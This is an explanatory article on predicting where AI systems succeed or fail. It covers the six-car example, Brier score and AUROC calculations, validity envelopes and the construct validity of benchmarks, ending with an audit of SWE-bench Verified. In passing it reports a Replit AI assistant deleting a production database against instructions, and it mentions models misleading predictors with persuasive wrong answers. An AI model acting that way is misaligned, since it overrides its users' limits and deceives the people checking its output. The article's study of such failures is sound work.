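# Predicting where AI systems will work: validity and predictability across tasks and domains

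## The problem: an average score does not say where a system will fail

Developers usually report an AI system's average success rate over a set of test questions. Someone about to use the system can infer little from that average about whether it will succeed on their particular question. The field of predictable artificial intelligence addresses this problem by studying whether people can predict when a system will give a correct, safe or otherwise useful result. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026), first submitted in 2023, introduced the field as a distinct research area.

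The mismatch matters most for general-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because people use them for tasks on which nobody has tested them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) described models that could solve very hard college-level mathematics problems but also make mistakes in basic arithmetic. Success on the harder problems was therefore not a reliable sign that a model could do the easier ones, though it usually is in people.

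### Six cars with the same score

Zhou, Casares and colleagues illustrate the problem with six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F. All six have the same expected performance, 62.5%, but they fail in different conditions. For each car, the paper shows a grid of how winding the road is against how foggy the weather is, with colours marking where the car succeeds fully, partly or not at all.

Car A's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is. A logistic function (an S-shaped curve that turns a number into a probability) predicts it quite well from that feature alone. The same kind of function works for car B, using fogginess instead. Predicting the success of cars C and D requires both features. No simple formula using these two features works for cars E and F, and a more complex one would help only if their failures follow a pattern.

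Suppose car A does badly on bends. Its owner can look at a map before setting out and take the train when the route is winding. Car E has the same three-in-eight chance of trouble, but its owner has only the road and the weather to go by, and no good way to tell from them which trips will go badly.

The paper concludes from this that, all else being equal, people should prefer the more predictable system. The caption in the 2023 preprint, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, put this more bluntly, as a question about which car is "the most predictable and hence better". That inference holds because the averages are equal. The paper also argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance, but the six-car example does not support that claim. Whether a predictable car at 62.5% is better than an unpredictable one at 95% depends on how much harm a failure causes and how many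 trips the owner can do without.

The example also makes forecasting easier because windingness and fogginess are easy to measure before a trip, and the reader knows from the start that they matter. Chatbot users are not given two such features.

The figure is adapted from *Not a Number* (Burnell et al., 2022), which studied agents attempting navigation tasks in a simulated environment as part of the Animal-AI competition. The paper found that agents with the same average performance could succeed and fail on very different tasks.

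### Instances, benchmarks and two meanings of "validity"

An instance is one concrete case given to a system, such as a single car journey or the prompt "712+123=". A task is a collection of instances, such as driving or adding two numbers. A benchmark is a set of tasks on which researchers compare systems. Zhou, Casares and colleagues call the system that performs the task the base system, to distinguish it from the forecaster, which predicts whether the base system will succeed. The forecaster may be another program, a person, or the base system itself. Predicting success is a different problem from performing the task, and often an easier one. When the task is driving, the forecaster has to estimate whether the car will arrive safely, but doesn't have to work out how to steer it.

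An instance is out-of-distribution when it comes from a task or conditions unlike those used to build the predictor. For example, driving on a foggy mountain pass is out-of-distribution for a predictor built from records of city driving in June.

The literature uses the word "validity" in two senses. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, it refers to the outcome of using a system. A validity indicator is a measurable result that arises from a system, a task and a user together, and that somebody wants to know beforehand. Safe arrival is one example. The paper's other examples include whether a chatbot's reply will break a content policy, how many hours a coding assistant will save a software firm, and how many people in an audience will buy a product after a speech that a language model wrote. Energy use and response time would also qualify.

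The second sense, construct validity, comes from psychological measurement and concerns the test. It is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues use both senses. They define the validity of a test in their glossary, and elsewhere write of "anticipating validity in novel situations", meaning success.

A test's construct validity is separate from how well a system scores on it. A language model may answer every question of a reasoning exam correctly because the questions were in its training data. Correctness, the validity indicator, is then perfect, but the exam has lost its construct validity because it now measures memory. A driving test in thick fog may be an excellent measure of driving in fog, even if a car fails all of it. Construct validity matters for prediction because a forecaster who reasons from a test score to a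 new case has to know what ability the score reflects.

### How to score a prediction

Suppose car A makes eight trips and arrives safely on five, or 62.5%. Before each trip, three people estimate the probability that the car will arrive safely. The first knows only the car's average and gives every trip a probability of 0.625. The second bases each estimate on the road. The third also looks at the road and ranks the trips in the same order as the second, but halves every probability out of caution.

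| Trip | Road | Safe arrival (1 = yes) | Average only | Road-based | Road-based, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | straight | 1 | 0.625 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 2 | straight | 1 | 0.625 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 3 | straight | 1 | 0.625 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 4 | straight | 1 | 0.625 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 5 | some bends | 0 | 0.625 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 6 | more bends | 1 | 0.625 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 7 | winding | 0 | 0.625 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
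| 8 | winding | 0 | 0.625 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| **Discrimination (AUROC)** | | | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| **Calibration gap** | | | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| **Brier score** | | | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Discrimination is a predictor's ability to tell successes from failures. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that the predictor gives a random success a higher probability than a random failure. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The five successes and three failures make fifteen pairs of one success and one failure. The road-based forecaster ranks fourteen of them correctly, so its AUROC is 14/15, or about 0.93. Its one error is giving trip 5, which failed, a probability of 0.6 and trip 6, which succeeded, only 0.4. The third forecaster halves these probabilities, which doesn't change their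 order, so its AUROC is also 0.93.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred trips an 80% chance of ending safely, about eighty should. To measure calibration, researchers group predictions with similar probabilities and find the gap between the mean prediction and the success rate in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE), and lower is better.

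The road-based forecasts give the four straight roads a mean prediction of 0.9, and their success rate is 1, so the gap is 0.1. The gap is zero for the two middling roads and 0.2 for the two winding ones. Weighted by the number of trips, the average gap is 0.10. For the cautious forecaster, who gave straight roads 0.45 although all four trips succeeded, the average gap across the same three groups is 0.36. Groups of two and four trips are used here only to illustrate the calculation; Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues use ten groups, each covering a tenth of the probability scale, on 16,108 instances.

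The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the mean squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome:

B = (1/N) Σ (fₜ − oₜ)²

Here fₜ is the forecast for trip t, oₜ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and N is the number of trips. For the road-based forecasts, the squared gaps are 0.01 four times, 0.36 twice and 0.04 twice. They add up to 0.84, and dividing by eight gives a score of 0.105. The cautious forecaster scores 0.245, slightly worse than the person who knew nothing about the roads, so bad calibration can cancel out the benefit of a good ranking.

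The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the true probability. If a trip has a 70% chance of success, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A forecast of 1 raises the expected score to 0.30, and a forecast of 0.5 raises it to 0.25.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) subtract the Brier score from 1, so that a higher score is better. They apply it to the confidence that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, express in their own work, but the calculation is the same no matter who makes the forecast.

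### What the average leaves out

The "average only" column is what a reader of a benchmark score has to work with. Its calibration gap is zero, and in that sense it is an honest forecast. Its AUROC is 0.5. The forecaster gives every trip the same number, so every pair of a success and a failure is a tie, and by the usual convention a tie counts as half. (The formula in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* counts only strict wins and would return 0 for a constant forecast, but the conclusion is no different: such a forecast cannot rank anything.)

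The same argument applies to averages other than 62.5%. The owner of a car with an average of 99.9% still cannot tell from that figure which one trip in a thousand will go wrong. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of the language model DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Someone who knows only that score has to assign the same chance of success to a very easy problem and a very hard one from the exam.

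The good calibration also lasts only as long as new instances resemble the old ones. If car A's owner moves to a mountain village where every road is winding, the average still gives a forecast of 62.5%, though both winding trips in the table failed. The road-based forecaster would adjust its forecast without any new data. An average depends on both the system and the mix of instances, so it changes when the mix changes.

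A success rate also counts every failure equally, so two cars with the same rate can differ in whether their failed trips end in a wrong turn or a crash. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a common situation in which most of an AI agent's failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

The Animal-AI results give a sense of how much accuracy a forecaster loses by relying on an average. Zhou, Casares and colleagues report Brier scores, where lower is better, for several ways of predicting whether an agent will succeed at a task. Always predicting the more common outcome scored 0.453. Using the overall success rate of all agents as the forecast scored 0.248, barely better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. Using each agent's own average scored 0.176. A model that also used the features of each task scored 0.148, and one with just three of those features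 (the size of the reward, its distance and a position coordinate) scored 0.154.

Most of that improvement came from knowing which agent was at work, and an average score provides that information. Averages are therefore of some use for choosing between systems, as Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues grant. The further improvement from 0.176 to 0.148 was modest in this competition, but it required information about the individual task, which an agent's average does not contain.

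Discrimination makes a forecast useful for a decision. If car A's owner accepts only trips with a road-based forecast above 0.5, she makes five trips and four end safely. If she raises the threshold to 0.8, she makes four trips and all end safely. If she knows only the average, she must accept all eight trips or none.

### Predicting, explaining and verifying

When a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, an engineer can try to work out why from its records. Much explainable AI research serves that purpose. Zhou, Casares and colleagues ask instead whether anyone could have foreseen the failure before the robot left. Predicting a failure doesn't require knowing its mechanism. Car B's owner needs to know that fog matters, but not how it affects the sensors.

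Predictions are also easier to check than explanations. We can check a prediction that a car will complete a trip by seeing whether it arrives, but a language model can give a plausible explanation of its answer that has little to do with how it reached that answer. Still, explaining failures and predicting them can help each other. An engineer who traces a crash to a camera blinded by fog knows that fog is worth measuring before the next trip.

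Engineers can seek a stronger guarantee by verifying that a system meets its specification, ideally for every input it may receive. But a general-purpose chatbot has no complete specification, and few users expect it to succeed at everything they might ask. Zhou, Casares and colleagues therefore distinguish provably valid systems, which are guaranteed to succeed on all inputs, from probably valid ones, which have a high average success rate. They propose aiming instead for predictably valid systems, whose successes and failures people can anticipate. Car A would fail verification because of winding roads, and its average score is poor, but its owner can still use it within its validity envelope, the range of conditions in which a good enough predictor indicates that it will work. She has to give up trips outside that range, and she still bears the risk that the predictor is wrong about the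 trips she takes.

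## What predictability means and how to measure it

Whether a car is predictable depends on which trips it makes, what its owner counts as success, and what she knows before she sets out. Zhou, Casares and colleagues include all three when they formally define AI predictability as the extent to which someone can anticipate the key validity indicators of an "AI ecosystem". Their formula measures unpredictability as the lowest average error that any forecaster with a fixed budget can reach.

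### Ecosystems, histories and horizons

An AI ecosystem is a set of instances, systems and users, together with a record of which user gives which instance to which system. It can be as small as one passenger taking one trip in one car, or as large as the market for language models. It includes users because the same behaviour can suit one person and not another. For example, a winding short cut after a heavy dinner may make one passenger sick but not another.

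The validity V of an outcome is a number. For a trip, V may be 1 for a safe arrival and 0 otherwise, or it may combine everything the passenger cares about, such as delay, comfort and damage.

The general definition also includes time. The history H contains the ecosystems, the outputs and their validity up to time t, and the horizon h is how far beyond t the forecast reaches. An owner can use the history to ask how likely her car is to complete its next trip given that the last five went well. Forecasts with a long horizon include a company asking, before anyone has trained a language model, how it will score.

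The expected validity 𝕍 is the average of V over everything that might happen:

𝕍(p, ℋ) = 𝔼[V at time t + h, given H]

Here 𝔼 means the average, p is the true probability of each validity value, and ℋ is the distribution that histories come from. Chance enters because nobody knows which trips will come up, and because the same history can lead to different values of V, for example when two people judge the same chatbot reply differently.

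### The formula for unpredictability

In the January 2025 version of their preprint, Zhou, Casares and colleagues state the conditions for a simpler formula. There is one instance, one system and one user at a time, nothing carries over from one case to the next, the horizon is zero, and the forecaster does not see the system's output. Unpredictability, Q, is then:

Q(p, ℰ, F_b) = min 𝔼[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ], over all p̂ in F_b

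| Symbol | Meaning | For a car trip |
|---|---|---|
| i, s, u | instance, system and user | the journey, the car and the passenger |
| ℰ | the distribution of instances, systems and users | the mix of journeys that passengers request |
| V and v | validity, and the value it turns out to have | safe arrival: 1 or 0 |
| p | the true probability of each value of V | the car's real chance of arriving safely |
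| p̂ | a predictor's estimate of p | the forecast before the trip |
| S | a proper scoring rule, where lower is better | the Brier score |
| F_b | the family of predictors that cost no more than budget b | logistic functions of at most b features |

Q is the lowest average loss of any predictor in the family. In the paper's example, a user called Alice sends requests to GPT-4, with no memory on either side. Q then measures how hard it is to predict whether GPT-4's replies will be valid for the kinds of requests Alice makes. The same model could have a different Q for another user.

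Suppose a car makes 100 trips. On the 60 trips in clear weather it has a 95% chance of arriving safely, and on the 40 in fog it has a 30% chance. It will complete 57 + 12 = 69 trips on average, so its expected validity is 0.69. A forecaster who can't use any features has to give every trip the same probability. The best choice is 0.69, with an expected Brier score of 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.214.

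A forecaster who can use one feature, the weather, predicts 0.95 for clear trips and 0.30 for foggy ones. Her expected score is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 on the clear trips and 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 on the foggy ones, which averages to 0.1125 over all 100 trips. The car and the trips are the same, but Q has almost halved because the family of predictors has grown.

### The part that no forecaster can remove

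The remaining 0.1125 comes from chance. Zhou, Casares and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. As with the 70% trip in the previous section, even the best forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.21. More generally, if the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The second term is the forecaster's error, which is zero when f equals p. The first term remains however good the forecaster is. For the coin, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, and a perfect forecast of 0.7 still scores 0.21. Statisticians call the irreducible part aleatoric uncertainty and the part that comes from missing knowledge epistemic uncertainty.

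Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the forecaster can observe. Perhaps the car fails in fog whenever visibility drops below 50 metres. A forecaster who knows only that it is foggy sees a 30% chance of success, while one with a visibility reading can predict almost exactly which foggy trips will fail. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) likewise point out in *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for predictions about language models, that seemingly aleatoric uncertainty can turn out to be epistemic once someone discovers a pattern. A Brier score of 0.21 is therefore the best possible for the coin but poor for this car in fog, and we can't tell from the score alone whether a better forecast is possible.

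The choice of validity indicator also affects how much of the outcome is left to chance. A car's safe arrival is easier to predict than its every turn and use of the brakes, because many different sequences of turns lead to a safe arrival, and predicting the exact sequence would require predicting what other drivers do. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a wedding invitation wants to know that the text will be usable, but may prefer not to know in advance what it will say.

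### The validity envelope

A passenger needs to turn forecasts into a decision about which trips to take. The validity envelope, which the previous section introduced informally, is the largest part of the ecosystem that meets two conditions:

1. The expected validity, according to the predictor, is at least ω.
2. The predictor's average loss is at most σ.

The second condition is necessary because the first relies on the predictor's own estimates. An overconfident forecaster who gave every foggy trip a 95% chance would easily meet the first condition, but he would fail the second because his average Brier score on those trips would be about 0.63.

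Suppose the owner of the car in our example sets ω at 0.9 and σ at 0.05, and uses the weather-based forecasts. All 100 trips together fail both conditions, with an expected validity of 0.69 and a loss of 0.1125. The 60 clear trips meet both, with an expected validity of 0.95 and a loss of 0.0475. If she refuses to travel in fog, she can expect a 95% success rate on 60 trips instead of 69% on 100. She avoids 28 of the 31 expected failures but also gives up 12 expected successes.

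Both limits in the definition apply to averages, so good trips can make up for bad ones. If the owner relaxes σ to 0.1, the largest set that meets the conditions contains the 60 clear trips and five foggy ones. Its expected validity is 58.5/65, or 90%, but each foggy trip still has a 70% chance of failing. An owner who wants protection on every trip can instead refuse any trip whose forecast chance of success falls below a threshold, a rule that Zhou, Casares and colleagues also describe.

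The limit on loss excludes cases where the outcome depends too much on chance, as well as cases where the predictor knows too little. If a car has a 70% chance of success on every trip, the loss is at least 0.21. An owner who knew these odds and was content with them would still have no envelope at a σ of 0.05.

### Comparing systems with different success rates

Q alone cannot rank systems. A forecaster who always predicts failure has zero loss on a system that always fails, as does one who always predicts success on a system that always succeeds. For systems between these extremes, Pacchiardi and colleagues show that a forecaster who always reports the system's success rate q gets a Brier score of q(1 − q). That score is 0.25 for a system that succeeds half the time and 0.0475 for one that succeeds 95% of the time, although neither forecaster distinguishes one case from another.

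*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* has this problem. It describes its metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but its overall measure of an agent's predictability is 1 minus the Brier score. An agent that gave its average success rate as its confidence before every task would raise its score from 0.75 to about 0.95 just by raising its success rate from 50% to 95%.

AUROC avoids the problem, since a constant forecast always scores 0.5. Winkler's 1994 score rescales the Brier score so that a forecaster who always reports the average gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. On the eight trips in the previous section, the road-based forecasts score 0.63. Halving each forecast lowers the score to −0.03, slightly worse than always reporting the average.

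These scores measure how good the forecasts are but not how useful the system is. Pacchiardi and colleagues capture both with an accuracy-rejection curve, which shows the success rate on the remaining instances as the user refuses more of them, starting with those least likely to succeed according to the forecasts. For the car in our example, the curve starts at 69% with no refusals and reaches 95% when the user refuses 40% of trips. The predictably valid region is the share of instances that the user can accept within a given error tolerance. At a tolerance of 5%, this car's region is 60% of trips. A car that always fails has a region of zero, however well we can predict its failures.

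The paper illustrates how this can reverse a ranking. System A has an accuracy of 0.66, and forecasts of its success have a Brier score of 0.132. System B has an accuracy of only 0.5, but forecasts of its success score 0.029. At error tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10%, a user can accept more of system B's answers than system A's.

Developers don't always have to give up accuracy to gain predictability. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained simple predictors for 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The predictors with the highest AUROC were all for models with high accuracy. Within that group, though, higher accuracy tended to go with lower AUROC, so a buyer choosing among the best models might still face a trade-off. The most accurate model in the group was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the pattern may differ for newer models.

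### Should predictability come before performance?

Zhou, Casares and colleagues argue that developers and users should put predictability first. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose system will succeed on every input, and users don't need it to.
2. An average success rate doesn't tell users which cases will fail.
3. Users who can foresee failures can avoid them, so an imperfect system is useful inside its validity envelope.
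4. Trust, liability, control, alignment and safety all depend on foreseeing outcomes.
5. Therefore, predictability should take priority over performance.

The six cars support the second and third steps. The paper supports the fourth by going through each goal in turn. A driver expected to take control in difficult conditions needs to know in time that they are coming. Liability applies when a different decision could have avoided a foreseeable risk. A car that serves its passenger's wishes has to predict that a winding road will make her ill.

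These steps show that users need some predictability, but not that more of it is worth any loss of performance, which the conclusion requires. The paper later acknowledges that the two are in tension and that people ultimately want both useful systems and good predictors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* makes a similarly broad claim that foreseeable failures are better than rarer ones nobody can anticipate.

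Whether a predictable car is better than an erratic one depends on how bad a failure is compared with how good a success is. Let a successful trip be worth 1, a refused trip 0 and a failed trip −c. If the owner of our car refuses to drive in fog, 100 requests lead to 57 successes and 3 failures, which are worth 57 − 3c to her. An erratic car with a 90% chance of success on every trip is worth 90 − 10c over the same 100 requests. The erratic car is better if c is less than about 4.7, and the predictable car is better above that. When c is between 9 and 19, only the predictable car is worth using, and above 19 neither is. The owner should probably choose the erratic car if a failure means a late parcel, but the predictable car or neither if it means a crash.

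Predictability shouldn't take strict priority over accuracy, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable but useless. Zhou, Casares and colleagues therefore suggest looking for systems on the Pareto frontier, meaning those for which no alternative is at least as good in both accuracy and predictability and better in one. In the Animal-AI competition, for example, the agent Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable. The paper suggests that a plot of the two qualities could show Juohmaru to be preferable. But neither agent is better on both, so the plot alone can't settle which to choose. That also requires judging how much each quality matters, as with the two cars.

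Developers can't make a system's successes easy to foresee just by keeping its behaviour simple. The paper tests this on a classifier that has to send consumer complaints to one of five departments. Suppose it sends every complaint to the fourth department, where 15% of them belong. A forecaster then knows where every complaint will go. But to foresee which ones will go to the right place, the forecaster has to work out which ones belong in the fourth department, and that is part of the task the classifier was given.

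The paper's figures for this example are less convincing. It defines predictability here as the chance that the best predictor correctly anticipates whether the classifier is right, and gives 0.70 for this classifier and 0.20 for one that picks departments at random. But a forecaster who always says "wrong" would beat both figures, with correct forecasts on about 85% of complaints for the first classifier and 80% for the second. This forecaster never identifies a correctly routed complaint, which is a reason not to measure predictability by the share of correct forecasts when successes are rare.

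The argument for choosing a predictable system over a stronger but erratic one is weaker when the output is easy to check. For example, a program might factor 90% of large numbers correctly, with no pattern to its mistakes. The user can multiply the factors together and discard the wrong answers, so she loses little by not knowing beforehand which ones will be wrong. She would have no reason to switch to a more predictable program that solved only 60%.

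The framework can handle this case. Zhou, Casares and colleagues distinguish anticipative predictors, which run before the system does, from reactive ones, which also use its output. If a reactive predictor multiplies the factors, Q falls to almost zero. Whether the program counts as unpredictable therefore depends on which kind of predictor we allow.

Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude from their benchmark any predictor that uses the model's outputs. They want to avoid running a model on questions it will predictably fail, and to prevent models from manipulating the predictor with persuasive wrong answers. These reasons matter more when answers are hard to check or when the system takes actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites a case in which an AI assistant from Replit, a coding platform, deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Checking the result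 afterwards would not have prevented the deletion. The case for prioritizing prediction before a system runs is strongest for failures like this one, which do serious damage before anyone can catch them.

### A property of the system, or of the system and its predictor?

One objection to calling an AI system predictable is that predictability depends on who is predicting. Car A, for example, is predictable only to someone with a map. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this, and their benchmark ranks pairs of a language model and a predictor. They write that a model is "only as predictable as the quality of its assessors", where assessors are the predictors.

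The formula for Q partly answers the objection because it takes the minimum over a family of predictors. A poor forecaster doesn't make a system unpredictable if the family contains a better one. Once we fix the family, the budget, the validity indicator and the mix of instances, Q describes the system, and we can compare two systems fairly. Any claim that a model is unpredictable therefore needs to specify all four.

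*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* makes one such choice. It measures predictability by how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, so the family in the formula has a single member. An agent can do badly on this measure even if other people can easily foresee its failures. For example, if car A's dashboard showed 99% before every trip, its owner could still use a map to predict which trips would fail. In law, the relevant family may be very wide. Zhou, Casares and colleagues suggest that liability depends on whether any available and conceivable diligent method could have predicted the harm.

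The larger difficulty is that researchers can rarely find the minimum. They train some predictors and measure the loss of the best one, which is an upper limit on Q, apart from sampling error. A low loss is good evidence that the system is predictable, but a high loss may mean either that its failures are random or that nobody has tried the right predictor yet.

Pacchiardi and colleagues' results show how hard it is to tell whether a model is intrinsically hard to predict or the predictors are too weak. For the low-accuracy models in their study, no predictor beat a constant forecast on Winkler's score, and the predictors with the most powerful features did worst. Pacchiardi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are intrinsically hard to predict. But they report results for only three classifiers, two of them forms of logistic regression, each with four ways of representing the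 text. The small language models they fine-tuned as predictors did worse than these classifiers. A different kind of predictor might still find a pattern.

The paper also examines the five wrong answers from GPT-4o for which its predictor had been most confident of success. It attributes these errors to the model rather than the predictor, because the questions were short and many seemed straightforward. But a question that looks easy to a person may have some feature that reliably causes the model to fail, and five examples can't rule that out.

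### When users respond to the forecasts

The simplified formula also assumes that the mix of instances stays fixed, but people change what they ask for once they see forecasts. Suppose the car's owner gets a warning before every foggy trip and stays at home. The success rate of her trips rises from 69% to 95%. All her remaining trips are in clear weather and have the same forecast of 0.95, so the AUROC of the forecasts on her new records is 0.5. Someone who saw only these records might conclude that the forecasts are worthless, although they caused the improvement. And because she no longer drives in fog, nobody will notice if a software update fixes the car's problem with it.

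Chatbot users have more options, since they can reword a request until the forecast looks good. The final version gets a better forecast partly because the chatbot will handle it better and partly because the predictor happens to be too optimistic about it. The more versions users try, the larger this excess optimism is likely to be. A predictor that was well calibrated on ordinary requests can then become overconfident on the ones it helped to select. Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn that people who know a predictor is screening a system may mistake increased safety for complete safety and rely on it too much.

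Because the general formula includes histories, it can represent some of this. In one example from Zhou, Casares and colleagues, people adapt their requests to a language model's past successes and failures, while scientists try to anticipate how dependent on it these people will become. To represent the effect of the forecasts themselves, we would have to include the predictor among the systems in the ecosystem. Each candidate predictor would then produce a different mix of requests, and the predictor with the lowest loss might be one that steers users towards easy cases. The paper lists such causal loops among its open theoretical questions.

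An operator can keep checking the forecasts by running a small random sample of the refused cases in simulation or under close supervision. This may be easy for a chatbot, but for a car in fog the operator has to rely on the simulator being realistic.

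## Whether a benchmark measures what it claims

Forecasts of how a language model will do on an untested task usually start from its benchmark scores. A high score can reflect something other than the ability the benchmark is named after, as in the example of the memorised reasoning exam. Forecasters therefore need evidence that a benchmark measures what it claims to measure, a property called construct validity.

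### How psychologists connect scores to abilities

An engineer can check a speedometer by timing the car over a measured kilometre, but there is no direct measurement of reasoning to check a reasoning test against. Psychologists have the same difficulty with tests of intelligence and personality. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed testing a whole theory of the trait, or construct. The theory consists of claims about how the construct relates to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called this web of relations a nomological network.

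For a reasoning benchmark, the network might include the prediction that a model's score will stay the same when only the names in a problem change. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites studies in which such changes, or simple paraphrases, shifted scores drastically. The failed prediction suggests that either the benchmarks measure something besides reasoning or the theory of how models reason is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

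In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described a way to check validity using only the correlations between tests. Tests of the same trait should rank people similarly even when they use different methods, such as an exam and an interview (convergent validity). They should agree less with tests of other traits (discriminant validity). If tests of two different traits agree mainly because both are multiple-choice, their scores partly reflect skill with the format.

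Samuel Messick later treated validity as a judgement about what a score means and how people use it. The evidence for it includes the test's content, how people arrive at their answers, how the test's parts relate to each other, how its scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of using it. On this view, validity belongs to an inference from a score, not to the test itself. For example, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, judge the benchmark GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on school maths word problems, but ask for more justification when people use it to draw conclusions about logical reasoning.

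*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) applies this view to AI. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes it as a framework that maps measurements to the specific claims people want to make from them and distinguishes the forms of validity involved. The framework also allows for the common case in which one group produces the measurements and another makes the claims.

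Researchers disagree about whether an account of validity based on inferences is enough. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that such an account does not settle what a word like "reasoning" means, and that a nomological network can. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) requires evidence that the trait being measured causes the differences in scores.

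A forecaster can often use a benchmark without knowing what ability it measures. If maths scores have tracked coding success across many models, they are useful for predicting coding success even if nobody can say what ability the two share. A theory of that ability matters more when the new cases are out-of-distribution, because the forecaster then has no track record and needs another reason to expect the relation to hold.

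### When sound results do not add up

Suppose a model correctly answers a hundred legal questions, each supplied with the relevant statutes. It may be good at legal reasoning, or only at finding an answer in a text that contains it. Both descriptions fit every answer, but they lead to different forecasts for a request that requires searching for current law. More questions of the same kind won't help us choose between them. Reynolds takes this problem and the term "projectibility" from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Projectibility concerns whether the evidence justifies extending a result from observed cases to specified new ones.

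Forecasts about real use often combine several such extensions from separate studies. Reynolds's main point is that two well-supported inferences don't automatically combine into a third. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the text, and a second study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a legal search application. These results don't establish that memos reviewed by lawyers will be almost free of errors, because the first study didn't test searching and the second counted only invented citations. If the application misses a controlling case on 20% of requests, a fifth of the final memos could be seriously defective even though both results are true.

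Reynolds recommends comparing five things before combining two studies: the system, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Studies of two legal products may differ on all five, even if both test "legal tasks".

Inferences can fail to combine even when all five match. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the quality of its draft and Z the quality of the memo after review. To predict Z from B, a forecaster needs:

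P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B), summed over the possible values of D

Studies of reviewers usually estimate P(Z | D), which leaves out the benchmark score. This matters if reviewers find the errors of high-scoring systems harder to spot. Suppose a strong system makes one error in each of 10 drafts out of 100, and a weak system does so in 50 out of 100. Reviewers catch 54 of these 60 errors, or 90%. A forecaster who applies that rate to both systems expects one bad memo from the strong system and five from the weak one. But perhaps the reviewers caught 49 of the weak system's errors and only five of the strong system's. Five bad memos would then remain from the strong system and one from the weak one, the reverse of the forecast.

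Reynolds grants that existing validity theory can accommodate all this. The paper contributes a procedure for checking the connections, and the full version takes a lot of work. Its worked example for a law firm uses 400 past requests, and two lawyers prepare reference answers for each. A firm can also skip the benchmark and measure errors in its own reviewed memos. Those measurements support a decision about the tool it tested, but a study of one tool can't show whether benchmark scores predict errors across tools.

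### What audits of benchmarks have found

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each paper defined the ability it tested, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended its claims. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

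The choice of tasks affects forecasts most directly. The review found that 12.3% of benchmarks used only readily available data, and another 27.0% used some. Bean and colleagues give the example of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which forbids calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

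These percentages describe what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid or invalid whether or not its creators argued for its validity. The reviewers' judgements were also only moderately consistent, with an agreement score of 0.52 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance) on the 46 papers that two of them read. Outsiders often can't check benchmark scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5% of the published results it collected lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them.

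Faults can also go unnoticed in a widely used benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. A model has to change the code, and automated tests check whether it succeeded. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024. In February 2026, it published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, which advised developers to stop using the benchmark.

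One fault was in the scoring. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder and a September 2026 page on the benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed.

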